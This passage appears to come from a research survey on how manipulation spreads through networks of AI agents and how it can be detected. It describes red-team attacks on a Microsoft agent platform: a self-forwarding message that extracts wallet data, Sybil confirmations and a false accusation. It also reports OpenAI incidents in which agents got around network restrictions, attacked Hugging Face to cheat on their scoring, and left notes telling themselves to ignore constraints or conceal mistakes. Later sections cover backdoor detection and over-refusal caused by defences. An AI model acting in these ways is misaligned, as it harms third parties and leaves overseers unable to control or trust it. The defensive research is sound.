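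Persuasion mattered more in debates. Three honest agents and one trained insider discussed difficult multiple-choice questions for three rounds, and the insider always argued for the same wrong answer. The honest agents' accuracy fell from 69% to 25%, even though the insider's model had fewer than half as many parameters as theirs. The best attack from earlier research reduced accuracy to 43%. The insider's base model, with a hostile prompt but none of the insider's training, reduced it only to 61%, so training accounts for most of the effect.

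The insider learned to present calculations that appeared to support the wrong answer, to sound certain, and to say that the group had already agreed. In one debate, an honest agent that had correctly added 1, 2, 3 and 4 to get 10 changed its answer to 12 after the insider gave a confident but wrong sum. A language model asked to find the insider in the transcripts picked it out in only 13% of debates.

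The attack worked because the honest agents were predictable. From the second round on, the predictor matched an agent's next answer 83% of the time, compared with 85% for a second answer from the honest agents' own model given the same text. The insider also knew the honest agents' system prompts, had records of earlier debates and could practise in about 3,000 live ones. An outsider might lack these advantages.

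The results carried over to some other groups without further training. In the number game, the insider was the strongest attacker against four of six other language models, but had no effect on Gemma-3-12B. It still worked against eight honest agents. It failed when it could talk to only one other agent, and such "leaf" attackers were also weak in Abedini's experiments.

The honest agents were still easy targets. One of the three in each debate was prompted to be extremely suggestible, and all three had to argue in one to three sentences, with no tools for checking claims. A triage agent that can query the logs, or a larger model that works through the sum itself, should be harder to fool.

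### Agents that resist also correct one another less

According to the formula, making agents more attached to their first beliefs reduces an attacker's effect. In the worked example, raising g from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced that effect from 0.64 to 0.17. But it also makes agents less responsive to an honest colleague with a good argument, who influences them through the same term of the formula.

Suppose all six agents are honest, but one starts out certain of the wrong answer while the other five are certain of the right one. They weight each other equally and have no retention. With g = 0.1, the mistaken agent moves 76% of the way to the right answer. With g = 0.5, it moves only 45% and still leans towards the wrong one. A higher g therefore makes the group harder to mislead but also less able to correct a mistaken member. Abedini and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between consensus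 and security, and expect it to matter most when the evidence is ambiguous and agents have good reason to listen to one another.

The number game with GPT-4o gives some evidence of the same conflict. In Sun and colleagues' results, three neutral agents always agreed when there was no attacker, while three stubborn ones agreed in 90% of games. The insider with a hostile prompt reduced agreement among neutral agents to 84%, but among stubborn ones only to 88%. Agreement fell most among suggestible agents, from 96% to 72%. However, each figure comes from only 50 games, and the trained insider reduced agreement slightly more among stubborn agents than among neutral ones.

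Some changes may protect a group without making every agent stubborn. In Abedini's fully connected network, the attacker misled 63% of moderately agreeable Gemini agents on common-sense questions, but 25% when the honest agents argued more persuasively. Abedini and colleagues also tested a defence that lowers w only for agents with a poor record.

Agents may also be able to learn which arguments to distrust. Ju, Sun and colleagues trained honest agents on debates with their insider, rewarding them for giving the same answers as they had without it. Training raised the agents' accuracy from 25% to 69% under attack, and from 69% to 71% without one. The agents also resisted the strongest earlier attack, so they had learned more than one insider's style. The formula gives a neighbour the same weight whatever it argues, so agents that can tell good arguments from bad ones may be able to avoid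 its trade-off. But the researchers did not retrain the insider against the trained agents, and a retrained insider might find arguments that still work.

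## Attacks and incidents on live agent platforms

Most of the experiments so far used agents created for the experiment, with a short history and one simple task. Agents in daily use have owners, private data, money to spend and weeks of stored notes. They could be easier to exploit because they can do more, or harder because they have other work to do. The evidence on them comes from a deliberate test at Microsoft, a public forum with poor security, and several incidents at OpenAI that involved no outside attacker.

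### Microsoft's test platform

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal platform with more than 100 agents. Each agent acted for a human principal and ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or a version of GPT-5. A timer activated each agent every few minutes, so it could act without waiting for instructions. The agents posted on a shared forum, sent direct messages, scheduled meetings, paid one another and traded in a marketplace. They also voted on one another's posts and comments, and agents with low reputation scores lost access to some tools.

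The platform made agents wait 30 minutes between posts and limited how often they could use tools. By the time of the test, the agents had weeks of conversation history.

### A message that circulated by itself

In one test, the attacker sent a single message to one agent, presented as a relay game, with instructions to send back private data from its principal's wallet, then pick another agent and forward the instructions. All six agents in the test group did so. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. This used more than 100 model calls, which the agents' principals paid for.

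Each agent forwarded the message to only one other, so the reproduction number was about 1 and the message persisted without multiplying. The test does not show how fast a message would spread if each agent sent it to several others, but it does show that agents with real tools and long histories can complete every step of the cycle. [Mind Viruses](#) had demonstrated the full cycle with agents built for the purpose.

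Some of the same researchers wrote in a later post, *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026), that the message passed through over 100 agents. The original account describes six agents and over 100 model calls, so the later figure is probably a mistake.

The same post offers a possible reason the game worked. Huang and colleagues suggest that safety training mostly covers tricks that would fool people, so models are less prepared for tricks that people would find absurd. In a simulated coffee market, two GPT-5.1 agents traded for 1,000 rounds without either accepting a loss. When the buyer used odd tactics a model had derived from unrelated Wikipedia articles, such as an invented treaty on coffee prices, the seller sometimes sold at a loss.

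### A false accusation

Another attack was meant to ruin an agent's reputation. Without posting anything publicly, the attacker persuaded one agent to post a false warning that a second agent was behaving suspiciously, then prompted a few others to upvote the warning and comment on it.

The warning drew comments from 42 agents, 299 in total. Some of them invented supporting details, such as a claim that the accused agent had been looking for access permissions. One agent objected that the thread was "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes. Low scores restrict an agent's tools on this platform, so objecting to a popular claim could also make an agent less able to do its work.

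Microsoft Research describes a cycle in which visibility brought comments, comments brought invented evidence, and votes made the thread more visible. Such feedback can produce a multiplier above 1, but the figures are not enough to calculate one. The agent that posted the warning wrote 108 of the comments, or 36%. Microsoft Research does not say how many of the other commenters the attacker had prompted, or how many comments an ordinary thread attracted.

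### Fake accounts that confirm one another

In a Sybil attack, one attacker runs several false identities that appear to be independent. Microsoft's attacker registered three agents with official-sounding names, using only the normal sign-up. Each wrote to the victim about the same invented audit and said the other two could confirm it, so when a victim tried to check the claim, it asked another agent run by the attacker.

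Suppose an agent thinks there is a 10% chance that an audit is genuine, and a confirming message is four times as likely if the audit is genuine as if it is not. Three independent confirmations multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 and raise the probability to 88%. If one person wrote all three, they count as one confirmation and should raise the probability only to 31%, but an agent that mistakenly treats them as independent will still reach 88%.

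Many agents complied, but others refused, including one that remarked that "a chorus is not a credential". One agent that complied received all three messages within eight seconds and replied with the names of five agents it had corresponded with, a summary of each conversation, and timestamps. Another ran a function that added the attacker's text to its own system prompt.

Sybil accounts also make it easier to assemble a committed minority. In the worked example with five memories, the critical mass was about 16.5%. An attacker who can create accounts freely would need only 20 to exceed that share in a population with 100 honest agents, without taking over any existing agent. A critical mass measured as a percentage therefore gives little protection where identity checks are weak, although limits on posting could reduce each account's reach.

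### Requests relayed by unaware agents

In the last attack, the attacker obtained private information without contacting the agent that held it. The attacker told an intermediary that its job was to welcome the target agent and ask about the target's setup. The intermediary wrote its own friendly questionnaire. Over five messages, the target revealed its principal's disability accommodation, medical schedule, preferred pharmacy and emergency contact, and the intermediary passed everything to the attacker.

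Rewording often destroyed payloads in longer chains, but here it helped the attacker because the goal had to survive only one hop. The new wording removed every sign of where the request came from, much as summaries lose caveats, so the target saw what looked like an ordinary request from a colleague. In other cases, agents forwarded fake security alerts to their principals, so the attack reached people the attacker had never contacted.

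### Protective habits and missing controls

A few agents became more cautious during the test without being told to watch for attacks. One had only a general instruction to protect its principal's data but began posting frequent warnings about suspicious content. Another wrote a statement of privacy principles that became one of the forum's top posts. Other agents later repeated the statement's language when refusing attacks that had worked before, and some new agents adopted its principles before anyone attacked them.

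Agents can therefore spread resistance to an attack through the same channels that spread the attack. But the false accusation was itself presented as a security warning, so a population that readily spreads warnings may also spread false ones unless its members check the evidence.

It is unclear how much these habits helped, because Microsoft Research reports no control runs or repeated trials and does not give success rates before and after the warnings appeared. The agents' accumulated history makes the test realistic, but also makes it hard to repeat from the same starting point. The tests show that each attack can work on a live platform, but not how often it would work, which models were most vulnerable, or whether the same agents would have refused if someone had approached them individually.

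### Moltbook

Moltbook, the public forum for agents, was an easier target for attackers. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) cites an analysis by the security firm Wiz, which found that only about 17,000 people owned the more than 1.5 million accounts registered about two weeks after launch. Each person had an average of 88 accounts. A few owners could therefore make it look as if many agents agreed. People could also post while pretending to be agents, so even an accurate count of accounts would not show how many agents took part.

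Wiz also found that it could read about 1.5 million access tokens, the credentials that let software act as a particular account. Anyone with a token could have edited or deleted that agent's posts and inserted instructions. An attacker could have written as a well-known agent without having to persuade it of anything. The finding does not show that attackers did any of this, and Moltbook has since fixed the flaw.

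Attempts at manipulation were common. An assessment that Tran cites counted 506 prompt injections in the forum's first 72 hours. Some injections were meant to make agents upvote posts or follow accounts. These counts don't measure how many agents obeyed. Other researchers attributed most of the injections they observed to a single actor, which fits the later finding by Papadopoulos and colleagues that a few accounts did most of the posting in nearly every attempt to start a self-spreading idea on the forum.

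A successful injection against a single agent could still have consequences well beyond the forum, because many Moltbook accounts belonged to personal assistants with permission to read their owners' email or run commands. Researchers also found malware in hundreds of "skills", add-ons that give OpenClaw agents new abilities. Like a poisoned shared model, a malicious skill can affect every agent that uses it.

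### OpenAI agents on a German wiki

Some of the clearest evidence that practices spread among deployed agents comes from incidents without an attacker. On 4 September 2026, four researchers led by the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety organisation, published a study of agents that had used a dormant German wiki for programmers as a message board. Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026) gives a total of about 18,000 posts across several sites. SiliconANGLE reports that about 17,000 of these were on the German wiki, which had received roughly 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents used more than 3,700 names, although one agent may have used several.

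The agents were apparently supposed to read the internet without writing to it. The researchers recorded the first attempt to edit a wiki on 11 May and the first successful post on the German site on 24 May. From 16 June, agents exchanged answers on a large scale. Agents that received a question early sometimes posted an answer, and agents that received the same question later used it. They also shared ways around the restrictions on their network access. When a human moderator began deleting pages, some agents made backup copies.

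The wiki worked as an unplanned shared memory. Agents could benefit from the work of earlier agents even if they were never active at the same time.

The researchers attributed the posts to OpenAI partly because many agents named the company and 98.5% of their edits on the German wiki came from Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI at first said it had not had a chance to review the study. The next day, it confirmed that its agents had used wiki sites as improvised message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

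Volunteers then looked for other examples, and by 10 September they had found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a school chemistry class. But Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that most of these finds were a few posts and that much of the activity had not been independently confirmed.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found that agents probably operated by OpenAI had written notes about their tasks in its public note-taking tool. The notes "did not appear to turn into coordination", the foundation said in a statement quoted by Greig (2026) in *Wikimedia Foundation*. Public notes may lead to cooperation only if agents find them, have similar tasks and gain something from the contents.

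### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a much more serious incident grew out of an OpenAI test of hacking skills. On 8 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, which it intended to keep isolated from one another. Some had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and began looking for ways to cheat. While doing so, they discovered other agents and set up a message board inside OpenAI's systems.

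*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what followed. Wijk and Cotra work at the evaluation organisation METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. More than 50 agents joined the board within a few hours of its first message. By 13 July, about 1,200 had used it and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to try to learn how OpenAI's test would score them.

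Once the attack was under way, more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board soon joined it. They recognised that it was unethical and outside their task, but reasoned that it would help the group's research. They were also generally inclined to help their peers, although no human had asked them to cooperate.

The board also developed something close to a [hub](#). One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board during its active periods, and the recipients often delegated parts to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to this coordinator. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply once many runs had ended, including those of all the attack's main coordinators. But the agents had also found little that helped them cheat, so the loss of the coordinators may not have been the main cause.

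Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents together reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had access to more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they noted in the text.

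### Agents that leave notes for themselves and others

OpenAI later published six more reports of misbehaviour under a voluntary disclosure scheme, summarised by Forlini (2026) in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. One report describes agents that used an internal software repository to share progress and ask each other for help. One agent read other agents' notes there, concluded that its task was probably impossible, and called their agreement "significant evidence".

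That conclusion may have been reasonable, but Sybil attacks exploit this kind of reasoning, and agents that read one another's notes do not provide independent evidence.

Agents have also reportedly written harmful notes for their own future use. During training of a version of OpenAI's Astra model, agents left notes 27 times telling themselves to disregard their normal constraints. During training of GPT-5.6 Sol, agents left notes telling later sessions to conceal mistakes. This is the memory cycle described earlier, except that the agent itself writes the harmful text, so a defence that checks only material from outsiders could miss it.

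### Spread or a shared cause

Agents can behave alike without influencing one another. OpenAI's agents ran on a small number of related models, and many had similar tasks and the same reason to look for shortcuts, so they might have done much the same thing alone. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that this kind of misalignment can be highly correlated, so that when one instance misbehaves in some situation, others are likely to do the same.

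Both causes probably contributed. Agents were willing to cheat before the Hugging Face board existed, since they found one another while looking for ways to do it. But specific answers and techniques clearly spread between agents. Agents used material that others had posted, and hundreds switched to attacking Hugging Face after one agent shared a way in and another confirmed that it worked. The number of participants is an imperfect measure of contagion because OpenAI started additional groups of agents on 10 and 11 July. Comparing these agents with similar ones that had no access to the board would help separate the two causes.

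The distinction matters less to an attacker than to a researcher. Agents already pursuing a shortcut will look for information about one, and may use it regardless of who wrote it. The public could edit the German wiki (Fortune, 2026), so an outsider could have posted false answers or instructions among the agents' notes. These accounts give no sign that anyone did.

### Poisoned training data

None of the cases above began with poisoned training data. The companies' attempts to make assistants favour them did not either, although Microsoft calls that practice "AI Recommendation Poisoning". So none of these incidents shows a bias entering a model through its training data and then spreading through a network of agents.

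The OpenAI incidents do suggest how behaviour could spread in the opposite direction, from a network of agents into a model. The wiki researchers could not tell whether the agents' tasks were part of training or testing. If they were part of training, and copied answers earned a reward, training may have made later versions of the model more likely to look for such answers. An outsider who controlled part of the message board could in principle have influenced what the model learned, but only if the false material earned rewards, which is harder to achieve than getting an agent to read it.

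## Detecting manipulation that is small in each agent

The last of the five premises is that checks on single agents miss small changes, such as a triage agent closing 8% of suspicious backup logins instead of 5%. For one agent over a short period, this follows from simple statistics. Depending on the attack, a defender may be better able to catch such changes by pooling many agents' logs or looking inside the model.

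### How much data a small shift needs

Suppose an agent normally chooses an option with probability p₀, and an attacker raises this to p₁. A standard test raises an alarm if the observed rate differs from p₀ by more than chance would produce 5% of the time. To have an 80% chance of noticing the shift, the test needs about n decisions:

n = {[1.96 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))] / (p₁ − p₀)}²

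The data needed to detect a shift is inversely proportional to the square of the shift's size, so a shift one fifth as large takes about 25 times as much data. The detection times below assume that each triage agent makes two relevant decisions a day.

| Shift | Decisions needed | One agent | Twenty agents pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 55% | 780 | 13 months | 20 days |
| 50% to 51% | 19,600 | 27 years | 16 months |
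| 5% to 8% | 480 | 8 months | 12 days |
| 5% to 6% | 3,900 | 5 years | 14 weeks |

Pooling works well when the nudge affects every agent. If only two of the twenty are nudged, the pooled shift is a tenth as large and takes about a hundred times as much data to notice. Pooled decisions also provide less information if the agents judge the same alerts. If m agents' decisions on an alert have a correlation of ρ with each other, the defender needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many decisions, which is 2.9 times as many for twenty agents with a correlation of 0.1.

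The figures in the table are for a defender who knows which behaviour to count and its normal rate. If the normal rate must be estimated from an earlier log, detecting a shift from 50% to 55% takes about 1,560 decisions from each period. A defender who doesn't know what to look for might track a thousand behaviours, and about fifty of them would raise false alarms at the 5% level. A threshold strict enough to make even one false alarm unlikely raises the number of decisions needed from 780 to about 2,400. A broad search is therefore practical, as long as the manipulated behaviour is one of those tracked.

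Slow drift is harder to notice. Suppose a team makes 2,000 decisions a month and an attacker raises the rate of one outcome from 50% by one percentage point each month. Comparing each month with the previous one raises an alarm only about 10% of the time, hardly more than the 5% expected when nothing has changed. After six months, comparing with the first month would reveal the drift with 97% probability. But an old baseline can become outdated for innocent reasons, such as new backup software that produces more harmless alerts. The defender could replay a fixed set of test alerts instead, but would then miss a nudge in the agents' notes or messages.

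Comparing behavior with the past can't reveal a bias that was present from the start. To find one, the defender needs an outside standard, such as alerts with known answers or a model that doesn't share the flaw. The forecast that Magistrali and Shani made from attack-free logs has the same limitation, since a bias already in those logs would count as normal.

Counting answers is also inefficient, because each answer reveals only which option the model picked. Some providers return the probabilities behind the answer, which would show a move from 50% to 55% almost directly. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) proposes tracking these probabilities for a single token after a fixed short prompt. Fine-tuning usually changes all of a model's weights, so even an unrelated prompt may reveal it. But new hardware or compressed weights can also change the probabilities, so a change doesn't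 prove that anyone has attacked the model.

### Looking for poison in data and weights

A company that trains its own agents can look for poison in the training data, but this may fail even if the company knows how the attack works. Draganov and colleagues tested 11 data-level defences against phantom-transfer data, which hid a preference in ordinary answers. None of them stopped the attack, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. They recommend that companies also examine the model's internals and audit its behaviour after training.

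*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several methods for finding what fine-tuning changed in a model. Each method measures the difference between a suspect model and the public model it came from, using their weights, internal activity or output probabilities, and turns it into ranked lists of words. If a trigger makes the suspect model talk about whales, "whale" should appear near the top, even if the examiner doesn't know the trigger.

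The researchers tested the methods on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. The best method, which compares weights, ranked a word describing the hidden behaviour in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The researchers already knew which word to look for, so this isn't a detection rate. An examiner who didn't know the word would have to recognise it among the others, and might also suspect a harmless model. In control models trained on the trigger but only with normal answers, one method ranked the trigger as highly as it did in the backdoored models.

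Petrowitsch and colleagues tried two evasions, and no method withstood both. Training the model to behave like the original when no trigger was present hid the backdoor from methods that compare activity or outputs, and rearranging the model's internal units hid it from methods that compare weights. All the methods also require a clean original, so they would miss poison already in the public model from pretraining.

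Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner instead tries to make a model reproduce poisoned examples it has memorised, then looks for strings that recur in them. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner may also miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

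A search can come close to a trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that was tested on a model whose trigger was a deployment marker. The method correctly ranked phrases about deployment first, but none of them activated the backdoor, so an examiner would have had a useful clue but no proof.

Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that no detector can catch every case, because undetectable backdoors are possible in principle. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) calls a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the altered model from an honestly trained one. The test may be black-box, where the tester can only send inputs and observe outputs, or white-box, where the tester can also inspect the weights. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks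 and Language Models* (2024) extends this work to language models.

This limit does not apply to a nudge that works without a trigger. A backdoor can stay hidden even if its effect is drastic, because testers almost never activate it. A nudge without a trigger is always active, so it has to change the model's ordinary answers. The change is too small to notice in a few answers, but anyone with an unmanipulated copy of the model can find it by asking both models enough of the right questions.

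### Reading an agent's internal state

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers, with the weights trained to detect something such as an attack. Researchers often measure its performance by AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

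In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect whether the latest tool result contained an injected instruction. They used eight open-weight models, with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, in simulated tasks such as banking and travel. The probes read the hidden state just before the model begins its answer, so a defender could still intervene.

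The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979 on tasks, attacks and agent instructions that were all absent from their training. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the best layer for each model using the same test data. The probes also performed well on injected text that an automated search had rewritten until it fooled the agent. A probe on the small model Qwen3-8B worked about as well on other models' transcripts as those models' own probes did, so it might help protect agents that run on closed models.

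Agents often obeyed an injected instruction even though a probe could detect it in their hidden states. Dong and colleagues used the probe to decide when to insert a short warning into the agent's reasoning. On difficult test cases, this reduced the attack success rate against Qwen3.5-27B from 34.6% to 0%, while the agent's success rate on clean tasks fell from 92.4% to 89.7%.

A probe with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. If the scores for attacks and harmless cases follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 catches half of all attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Suppose one tool result in a thousand contains an injection. Among 100,000 results, the probe would flag about 50 of the 100 injections and about 1,000 harmless results, so about one alarm in twenty would be real.

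A more basic limitation is that these probes learned to recognise explicit instructions. There is little reason to expect them to detect [covert cues](#) such as a list of animals, a choice of synonyms or a true but suggestive post, because these contain no instruction. The probes would also miss a biased model that is reading clean text.

Other probes can detect a backdoor as it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites AUROCs above 0.99 for such probes in models built to misbehave after a trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out, however, that these probes require a hypothesis about the hidden behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models trained to switch from English to French or German after a trigger, and found internal features that almost perfectly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it. But these features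 did not always control the switch, so suppressing them might not prevent it.

### Watching the messages between agents

A disturbance that is small in every agent can be large across the whole system. In *SAIGuard*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked the tools of one agent in a team of six and compared the run with a normal one. No agent's state deviated by more than 3%, but the state of the whole system deviated by 51.78%. This is consistent with the premise that checks on single agents miss the change, but the size of the gap depends on how the researchers combined the agents' states. If six similar states each change by at most 3%, their average cannot change by much more than that.

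*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the pattern of communication to find compromised agents. After each round, it converts the agents' messages into numbers that represent their meaning and records who wrote to whom. A graph neural network, which repeatedly combines each agent's numbers with those of its neighbours, then estimates the probability that each agent is compromised. G-Safeguard cuts the outgoing links of suspected agents.

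Wang and colleagues trained G-Safeguard on teams of eight agents and then tested it on teams of up to 80. In a team of 65, it reduced the share of agents that behaved wrongly after three rounds from 50.8% to 11.5%. But when the attack came through the tools of Claude 3.5 Haiku agents, more agents misbehaved with G-Safeguard than without it in all four network topologies. Some agents are also already compromised by the time G-Safeguard identifies an attacker.

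G-Safeguard's accuracy in recognising memory-poisoning attackers was mostly above 75%, even for the models where it did worst. This figure counts missed attackers and false alarms together. Later tests of such detectors used teams of eight agents, three of them attackers, where labelling every agent honest would be 62.5% accurate.

Some of these tests also assume that the defender knows how many attackers there are. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) always labels the three agents with the highest scores as attackers, even if the team has none.

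G-Safeguard learns from labelled examples of malicious agents, which *BlindGuard* (2025) argues are often unavailable. SAIGuard instead learns from attack-free runs. It simulates how an incoming message would affect the whole network and flags messages with unusual effects. Shi and colleagues tested several detectors against prompt injection, tool attacks, memory poisoning and altered messages. On average, attacks succeeded 34.6% of the time without a defence, 20.3% with BlindGuard, 17.4% with G-Safeguard and 5.4% with SAIGuard. On memory poisoning, SAIGuard caught 99.0% of the harmful messages, and 98.4% of the messages it flagged were harmful.

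SAIGuard could still miss a nudge, because its threshold is set well above the variation in normal runs. It would also treat the attacker's bias as normal if the supposedly clean runs it learned from already contained that bias.

Detectors that work without labels have also done poorly on ordinary mistakes. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 detectors on errors agents made while solving escape-room puzzles. With fully labelled training data, G-Safeguard reached an AUROC of 0.83, but XGBoost, a general-purpose method that works on a table of features, reached 0.88. Among detectors without any labels, only language models reading the transcripts did noticeably better than chance, at 0.54–0.60. Deliberate attacks could be easier or harder to detect than these accidental errors.

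### Statistics for a whole population

Agents can coordinate in ways that no single message reveals. In *Critical Mass*, a workshop paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Jenkins proposes measuring this coordination with mutual information, which is how much one agent's behaviour reveals about another's. Suppose two agents each write "open" or "pending", apparently at random, and a third closes an alert whenever their words match. An observer who sees both agents' words can predict every closure, but one agent's words alone don't help. Jenkins separates this kind of information from other dependencies between agents to help distinguish collusion from useful teamwork.

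Jenkins also derives thresholds for population size, network density and communication bandwidth above which collusion becomes self-sustaining, and tests the framework in simulations. A search for hidden coordination in a real population could be enormous, since 1,000 agents form about 166 million groups of three. Copies of one model also behave alike without communicating, which could cause false alarms.

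Before a population tips, it may recover more slowly from small disturbances. In the feedback model described earlier, a disturbance is multiplied each round by s, the slope of the group's response. It halves in one round if s is 0.5, but takes almost seven rounds to halve if s is 0.9. Slower recovery makes successive measurements more alike, a property called autocorrelation. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (Tang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that used autocorrelation to estimate how likely an extreme event was. Autocorrelation would give little warning if an attacker added enough committed agents all at once.

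### Tracing a shift to its source

A defender can detect a shift from the population's average alone, but needs separate data on each agent to find the source. Testing twenty agents individually for a shift from 50% to 55%, with the false-alarm threshold adjusted for twenty tests, takes about 1,500 decisions per agent, or 30,000 in total, compared with 780 for a single test on the pooled decisions.

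Feedback between agents makes the source of a manipulation harder to find. If a nudge of 3 points grows to 9, two thirds of the shift comes from agents reacting to one another. An attacker can also pass a request through an unaware agent, so investigators who trace the request back may get only as far as an agent that did nothing suspicious.

Researchers have mostly studied an easier problem, failure attribution, which means finding the earliest step whose error caused a run to fail. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) distinguishes step accuracy (identifying the exact step) from agent accuracy (identifying only the responsible agent). In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), every method tested had markedly lower step accuracy than agent accuracy. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent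 Systems* (May 2026) reports that even agent accuracy had remained below 55% on Who&When, a widely used collection of failed runs.

Detection is difficult partly because many agents can repeat an error that only one of them introduced. In *BLADE*, Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) describe a run in which a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the US presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart. An agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reached the final answer. BLADE examines handovers between steps and classifies whether the recipient introduced, inherited or repaired an error. On 1,228 failed runs, its step accuracy was 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points higher than when the same model judged the whole transcript at once.

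The first error in a chain can also be the hardest to notice. In MAADBench, detectors generally caught it slightly less often than similar errors that occurred alone, but most types of detector caught errors in the middle of a chain more often.

Failure attribution also assumes that correcting one decisive mistake would have made the run succeed. Manipulation through many small cues may involve no such mistake. In the earlier example, twenty cues together raised the probability of an answer from 6% to 96%, and removing any one of them would lower it only to 95%.

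The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, can divide responsibility among many agents. It imagines the agents joining in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the outcome when it joins:

φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

S is the set of agents that joined before agent i, and v(S) is the outcome when only those agents act as they did. Suppose a break-in goes unnoticed only if triage agent A and at least one of agents B and C close the alert. A is then responsible for two thirds of the outcome, and B and C for one sixth each.

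Tang and colleagues applied this to individual actions in simulated economies, financial markets and social networks. They replaced some actions with safe ones chosen by experts and ran the simulation again. A small group of agents usually drove the extreme event. Four agents acting five times each take 20 actions, which have over a million possible subsets, so the researchers estimated the values from samples. The estimates were nearly the same as the exact values. With 1,000 samples per action, 20 actions still require about 20,000 evaluations, and 1,000 actions would require about a million. Testers can also use Shapley values before an attack. *MASTRIKE* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses them to rank agents by how much the system's safety depends on each one.

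*Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* uses a version that doesn't require rerunning anything. It divides a measure of activity on one topic among 1.67 million accounts on the social network Bluesky. The top 10% of accounts by followers contributed 24%, but in samples of 100 drawn from the most visible accounts, the same group contributed 48%. A defender who examines only prominent agents could therefore overestimate their role. The shares also don't prove causation, because they come from a formula based on followers, posts and replies, not from removing accounts and observing the effect.

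If an attacker nudges all twenty triage agents equally and they play the same role, each agent's Shapley value is a twentieth of the outcome. This division is correct, but it doesn't reveal that the bias came from a model or file the agents share.

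## Defences and what they cost

An operator can limit a manipulation without knowing where it started. For a payload to spread through a team, an agent has to accept it and send it through a channel, it has to influence the next agent, and it has to remain in an agent's memory. A defence can interrupt any of these steps, but agents need the same steps to cooperate, so most defences also interrupt some legitimate work.

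### Making each agent harder to persuade

*Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) measured how well defences protected a team of agents and how much they reduced its cooperation. The researchers simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents and sent one of them a message meant to make the team cause an explosion. Some teams had an extra safety instruction in their system prompts. Others had a "vaccine", an invented memory of receiving a different malicious request and handling it safely. The passive versions only encouraged caution or refusal, while the active ones also had agents warn their colleagues. The researchers ran 36 simulations for each defence on each of five OpenAI models from 2024. To measure the loss of cooperation, they separately sent the agents unusual but harmless requests.

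| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive planted memory | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active planted memory | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The instructions prevented nearly half of the explosions but made agents refuse many harmless requests. The planted memories did not increase these refusals on average. This may be because a concrete example shows an agent what an attack looks like, while a general warning makes it suspicious of anything odd.

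The effects behind these averages varied widely between models. In one version of GPT-4o, the active instruction stopped every attack, but acceptance of harmless requests fell from 91.7% to 16.7%. GPT-4o mini caused an explosion in half of its runs with or without the passive memory. Accepting an odd request is only a rough measure of cooperation, and the attackers did not adapt their messages to the defences. The short warning that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested against self-spreading ideas was more effective.

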